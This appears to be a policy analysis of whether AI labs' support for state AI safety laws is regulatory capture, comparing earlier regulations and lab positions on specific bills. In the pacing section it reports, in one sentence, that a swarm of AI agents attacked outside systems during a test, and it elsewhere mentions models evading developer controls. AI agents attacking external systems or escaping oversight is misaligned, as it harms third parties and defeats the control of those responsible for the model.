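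The most serious new competition came from e-cigarettes, which spread while the FDA's tobacco rules covered only cigarettes and a few other products. Juul launched in 2015 and led the American e-cigarette market within three years. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, then paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul. The FDA had extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, so their makers eventually had to submit scientific evidence to stay on the market. In October 2021 the agency authorised its first e-cigarette, a Reynolds product. As with drug approval, a large company can more easily pay for the studies and survive the wait.

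An AI law would resemble the tobacco law if it left existing models on the market and required permission for new ones. The state acts contain no such clause. A law requiring approval before release, such as the proposed federal MONITOR Act, would come much closer, especially if it exempted models already in use.

### Toy testing and Mattel's laboratories

The toy safety law shows how a rule with no exemption for small companies can protect the market leader even if nobody intends it to. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. Congress responded in August 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and required outside laboratories to test children's products. The testing requirement applied to people who carved wooden toys at home as well as to Mattel.

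Testing costs depend mainly on the number of designs and materials, not on the number of toys sold. If testing a design costs $1,000, a maker of 200 wooden trains must add $5 to the price of each one to cover it, while a company that sells 200,000 adds half a cent. Entering this industry also costs little, so a modest testing bill can exceed everything else a home business spends on a new toy. Under the entry model used earlier, a testing requirement would keep many small makers out.

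Mattel, whose recalls had helped prompt the law, complied more cheaply by testing its toys in its own laboratories. The law allowed this if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that a company's laboratory protected consumers at least as well as an independent one and was safe from pressure by management. Mattel's laboratories won this approval in 2009. Any manufacturer could apply, but small ones were unlikely to have a laboratory, and those without one had to pay for outside testing.

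The commission postponed enforcement of many of the testing rules, and in 2011 Congress gave the smallest makers permanent relief. A company qualified if it earned no more than $1 million a year from consumer products and made no more than 7,500 units of the toy. It still needed outside tests for some of the most serious hazards, such as lead paint and small parts. The relief came three years after the original law, too late to help any maker that had already left the market.

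It is hard to tell whether the testing rule increased Mattel's market share, because Mattel's sales also depend on how popular its toys are, and isolating the rule's effect would require an estimate of sales without it. The evidence that the rule put small makers at a disadvantage is much stronger. Their higher testing cost per toy follows directly from the way testing works, and Congress later changed the law to reduce that cost.

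Third-party audits of AI developers could create a similar problem, though Illinois avoids most of it by setting a revenue threshold and requiring auditors to be independent. A future law would come closer to giving leading labs Mattel's advantage if it required outside tests of every frontier model but let labs with approved testing teams test their own. A newcomer without such a team would then have to hire one or pay an outside tester, and the public would have to trust the leading labs' own results.

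### How closely the cases match the AI laws

| | GDPR | 2009 tobacco law | 2008 toy safety law | State AI framework laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | Covered | Covered | Covered; partial relief from 2011 | Exempt from the framework; a short list of duties above the compute threshold |
| Main costs | One-off compliance work, plus a continuing cost of using data | Evidence and waiting time for new products; fees based largely on market share | Largely fixed for each design | Largely fixed for each company, plus a yearly audit in Illinois |
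| Restriction or disclosure | Restricts the use of data and requires disclosure | Restricts new products and advertising | Bars products that fail safety limits and requires tests | Requires disclosure and holds developers to their own frameworks |
| Did the leader's share rise because of the rule? | Yes for Google among website vendors, at least briefly | No clear rise; the rule may have protected an existing lead | Unknown | Too early to tell |
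| Closest counterpart in AI | The EU's AI Act | Approval before release | Mandatory outside testing | – |

None of the three older laws closely resembles the state acts. All of them applied to small companies from the beginning, and the tobacco and toy laws could keep a product off the market. The American securities rules in the previous section are a better match, because they combine disclosure, an outside audit and a size threshold. The costs of those rules explained little of the fall in the number of listed firms.

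The GDPR research is more relevant to the EU's AI Act, which has no revenue threshold. The comparison is still imperfect, because the GDPR covers millions of organisations, including shops and app developers with almost no money, whereas a company that can train a model above the AI Act's compute threshold can afford a good deal of legal advice.

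## What the labs' support for state laws shows

Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation for five years, but the AI labs have been less consistent in their positions on regulation. Several fought a California safety bill in 2024, and in 2026 two of them supported an Illinois law that makes them pay to be audited. Critics treat a lab's support for a law as a sign that the law protects the lab. That inference works only if a lab with another motive would have acted differently from one seeking protection.

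### Positions on four bills

A dash in the table means that the company took no prominent public position of its own.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned towards support | Endorsed before passage | Criticised an early version, welcomed the signing | Supported |
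| OpenAI | Opposed | No endorsement; "pleased" after the signing | Welcomed the signing | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | – |
| Meta | Opposed | Mild approval after the signing | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | – |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, favoured passing it | – | – | – |
| Trade groups | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed, mainly over audits |

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed as the bill did. In a July 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, the company offered to support the bill if he amended it. It objected to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had happened, and to creating a new state agency for frontier models. It wanted the law to let companies choose their own precautions and punish them for catastrophes they caused. In August, legislators dropped the agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Amodei then wrote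 to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain, and Anthropic never formally endorsed it.

OpenAI opposed even the amended bill, arguing that it would drive engineers out of California and that regulating frontier AI should be left to Congress. Google and Meta also opposed it. Musk wrote that California should "probably pass" it, although his company xAI was only a year old and had no safety framework. OpenAI and Google both had one, so already having a framework did not make a lab support the bill.

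Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, welcoming its disclosure duties as an alternative to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it was the only major lab to back the bill. OpenAI had written to Newsom that August, asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reports that OpenAI was "pleased" with the finished law and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. Both companies made these remarks after the bill was signed, when praise could no longer affect whether it became law, so the remarks are weak evidence of what either company wanted.

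Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying also weakened the bill. Some of the changes helped newcomers, especially the higher revenue threshold.

In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic said that New York's bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies, an objection that a company seeking a moat would have little reason to make. In December Governor Hochul signed a version that she had agreed to bring into line with California's law. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and urged Congress to follow.

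In Illinois, the two labs supported SB 315 throughout its passage. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Late amendments clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. These changes addressed concerns from Anthropic as well as from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation.

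Google and Meta took no prominent position on the Illinois bill, but both belong to NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed it. Membership lets a company resist a law without opposing it under its own name, although a trade group does not speak for every member on every bill.

Anthropic has also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. All three labs have the revenue and staff to comply, so if such rules mainly protected established labs, all three would have a reason to support it.

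### One national law, but how strict?

Both labs that supported SB 315 would prefer a federal law. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the federal government had the resources and expertise to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The company's federal blueprint of June 2026 pursues the same aim through "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company with this plan has good reason to support a state bill that resembles the others, because each similar state law makes their shared text a more natural choice for Congress.

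Anthropic has been more willing to accept different rules in different states. In 2025 it repeatedly opposed a proposal to block state AI regulation for a decade. In June 2026 it asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). That month Amodei also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In the essay Axios was reporting on, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he concluded that transparency laws, Anthropic's main cause until then, were no longer enough.

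The federal bill that Anthropic was privately showing to members of Congress that autumn was much weaker than its public statements had suggested. After Politico published the draft in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, drew attention to four features:

- Outside evaluators would assess developers, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.
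- To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.
- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.
- The bill would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

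The grounds for blocking a model were also narrow. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

This draft is the best evidence that an established lab has tried to head off stricter law, but it is poor evidence that the lab tried to keep newcomers out. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Such audits would give the public less protection, but they would also lower the cost of entry for new developers.

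Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Cimino also said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who accepts in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft bill is an opening request rather than a company's ideal law, but thinks a request this weak shows what Anthropic would settle for.

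### A liability shield and campaign money

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed a second Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for disasters. WIRED reported in April that the bill covered incidents in which a frontier model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in property damage. A developer would escape liability if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Anthropic opposed the bill.

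A shield like this could make a safety framework worth more to a lab than it costs. Suppose a lab faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of owing $10 billion after a catastrophe. A law that removed this liability would save it an average of $10 million a year, over six times the $1.56 million estimate for a year's paperwork and an audit. A newcomer that published the same reports could claim the same protection, but only if its model met the bill's threshold for a frontier model, $100 million in computing costs.

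The industry's campaign money has gone to both sides. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC devoted to AI, wants a single national framework instead of a patchwork of state rules. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, who accuses the labs of seeking an oligopoly. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

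Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is about 22 times the $910,000 that, according to Gizmodo, the company spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, but less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised by the time of the announcement.

Andreessen Horowitz's spending does not clearly show that investors in start-ups regard the state laws as a barrier, because the firm has invested in OpenAI as well as in Mistral and Thinking Machines. A moat would help one of its investments and hurt others. If state regulation protected OpenAI from competition, Brockman, its president, would be paying to weaken his own company's protection. He may disagree with the company's policy staff, or he may want the national framework that both OpenAI and Leading the Future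 prefer.

### The proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei turned from disclosure to the speed of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that development should be paced because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. He proposed that each lab give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second might break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted by Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

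Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. These men run Anthropic's closest competitors, so critics saw the beginnings of a cartel. Amodei helped the critics' case by writing in the essay that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. He wants product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline the industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Anthropic took a similar position in its first letter on SB 1047, where it preferred punishment for actual catastrophes to rules set in advance. Sacks also thinks the fear of AI is exaggerated, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News'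 *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

A lab's refusal to slow down on its own is weaker evidence of its motives than Sacks suggests. In the earlier example, a three-month wait cost a company nine times as much when it waited alone as when all its rivals waited with it. A lab that sincerely feared its next model would therefore want its rivals to slow down too, and so would a lab trying to organise a cartel.

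The terms of an agreement to slow development would reveal more. If only the leaders worked at half speed for a year, a challenger twelve months behind would make up six months, but it would make up nothing if the limit bound everyone. Amodei says he wants a limit that binds only the leaders, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. No agreement exists yet whose terms could confirm this.

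On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and government control of the pace. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor, but he still opposes a general pause. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it was already doing part of what it wanted Congress to require of others.

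*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Sacks again called it regulatory capture. The plan may matter more after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass an AI bill, even if the White House resists.

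Critics who want more regulation are also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The objection holds even if Amodei's concern is genuine, because a leader benefits from any rule that preserves the current ranking.

### What Anthropic told investors

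Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 is useful evidence because securities law punishes companies for misleading investors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning in the filing that its stance on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". This goes beyond the usual legal caution, since President Trump, as Lansing recalls, had already called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company".

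Another passage, which Lansing quotes, suggests a commercial reason to support disclosure laws. Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. Anthropic would therefore gain from a law that made its competitors publish as much as it does. Those competitors must be large enough for regulators to care about, so this is a reason to bind OpenAI, Google and xAI rather than a start-up.

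The filing also shows how much Anthropic's business depends on speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Limits on every lab would free Anthropic from choosing between its safety concerns and its market position, and could also protect its lead.

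### Six explanations compared

At least six motives could lead an established lab to support regulation, and a company can have several at once.

| Motive | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding entrants | Support for low thresholds and high fixed costs; resistance to exemptions | Anthropic's requests for more detailed disclosure and perhaps wider coverage | Support for laws that exempt small firms; Clark's complaint about RAISE; opposition to SB 1047 |
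| Binding close competitors | The labs that already do most support laws that make other large labs match them | Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53; its complaint about less transparent competitors | OpenAI and Google also had frameworks but did not endorse SB 53 |
| Forestalling stricter law | Support for mild bills, and for a federal law that overrides the states | Early objections to SB 1047; Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November outline, which is much stricter than the state acts |
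| Getting uniform rules | Support for bills that copy existing ones, and for a national standard | OpenAI's record since 2025 | Anthropic's opposition to a ban on state laws; support for an audit that only Illinois requires |
| Reputation | Public support for popular laws that cost little; weaker demands in private | Praise for laws after signing; the gap between Anthropic's speeches and its draft | Positions that angered the White House |
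| Concern about risk | Support for costly rules, and some costly steps taken alone | Embedded evaluators; the November outline | The leaked draft; OpenAI's support for a liability shield |

Most of the evidence fits several rows, so it should not change anyone's mind much. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to want to exclude entrants or to be worried about risk. If the first kind of lab would endorse a law like SB 53 50% of the time and the second kind 60% of the time, an endorsement raises the probability that the lab is worried about risk only from 50% to about 55%.

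A lab's argument for exempting small developers should be stronger evidence of concern. If a lab seeking a moat would make that argument 10% of the time and a worried lab 60%, the probability of concern rises to 86%. But legislators may refuse to pass any bill without an exemption, and then even a lab that wanted a moat might accept one to get the rest of the law. If that makes a lab seeking a moat 40% likely to argue for the exemption, the probability of concern is only 60%.

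The theory that labs want to exclude entrants is harder to reconcile with OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047. Of the four bills, it would have been the most expensive for a newcomer that trained a frontier model, and therefore the most effective barrier to entry.

Critics can reply that the bill would have burdened the labs too much as well, so the labs might want a moat in general and still reject this one. That reply is sound, but it narrows the critics' case. The labs opposed the bill that was burdensome enough to deter entrants, and the laws that two of them now support require little and mostly exempt entrants. A law that burdened newcomers heavily and the labs very little would fit the theory, but none of the four bills comes close.

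Lab support for the Illinois audits is surprising, because companies seldom ask to pay for their own inspections. It can be explained partly by the audits' small cost to a lab with billions of dollars in revenue, and by Anthropic's promise of outside compliance reviews before the law existed. A lab that expects some regulation may also prefer an audit against its own promises to one against a government standard.

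That, together with OpenAI's wish for matching state laws, would be enough to explain its support. It does not fully explain Anthropic's support, because Amodei has since asked for evaluators inside the labs and limits on the speed of development. On the evidence so far, Anthropic seems to have real concern about AI, but also to want rules that bind its large competitors and to strongly dislike giving officials broad discretion over its own models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how that dislike put it at odds with safety advocates who are usually its allies. A wish to keep out start-ups explains the least about either company's actions on state laws.

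### Interest and sincerity

Even proof that a lab profits from a law would not show that the law is bad. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. It began supporting international limits on them in 1986, after researching substitutes it could sell instead. Governments agreed on limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. DuPont's commercial interest was a reason to check the science and the treaty's terms carefully, but it had no bearing on whether the chemicals were harmful.

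How much the public gains from an AI law depends on how much harm the law prevents and how it affects prices, quality and the entry of new labs. A lab's profit from the law matters if it comes from weaker competition, because customers then pay for it. If the lab profits because a careless competitor has to spend more on safety, the public may gain too.

A founder who sincerely fears AI could still support a licensing system so slow that no new company survives the wait, and this would harm competition as much as if the founder had acted out of greed. Sincere concern may even make such a system more attractive. Lansing quotes Anthropic's stated reason for building frontier models, which is that it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Someone who believes this has a conscientious reason to want fewer developers at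 the frontier, and may see a barrier to entry as a safety measure.
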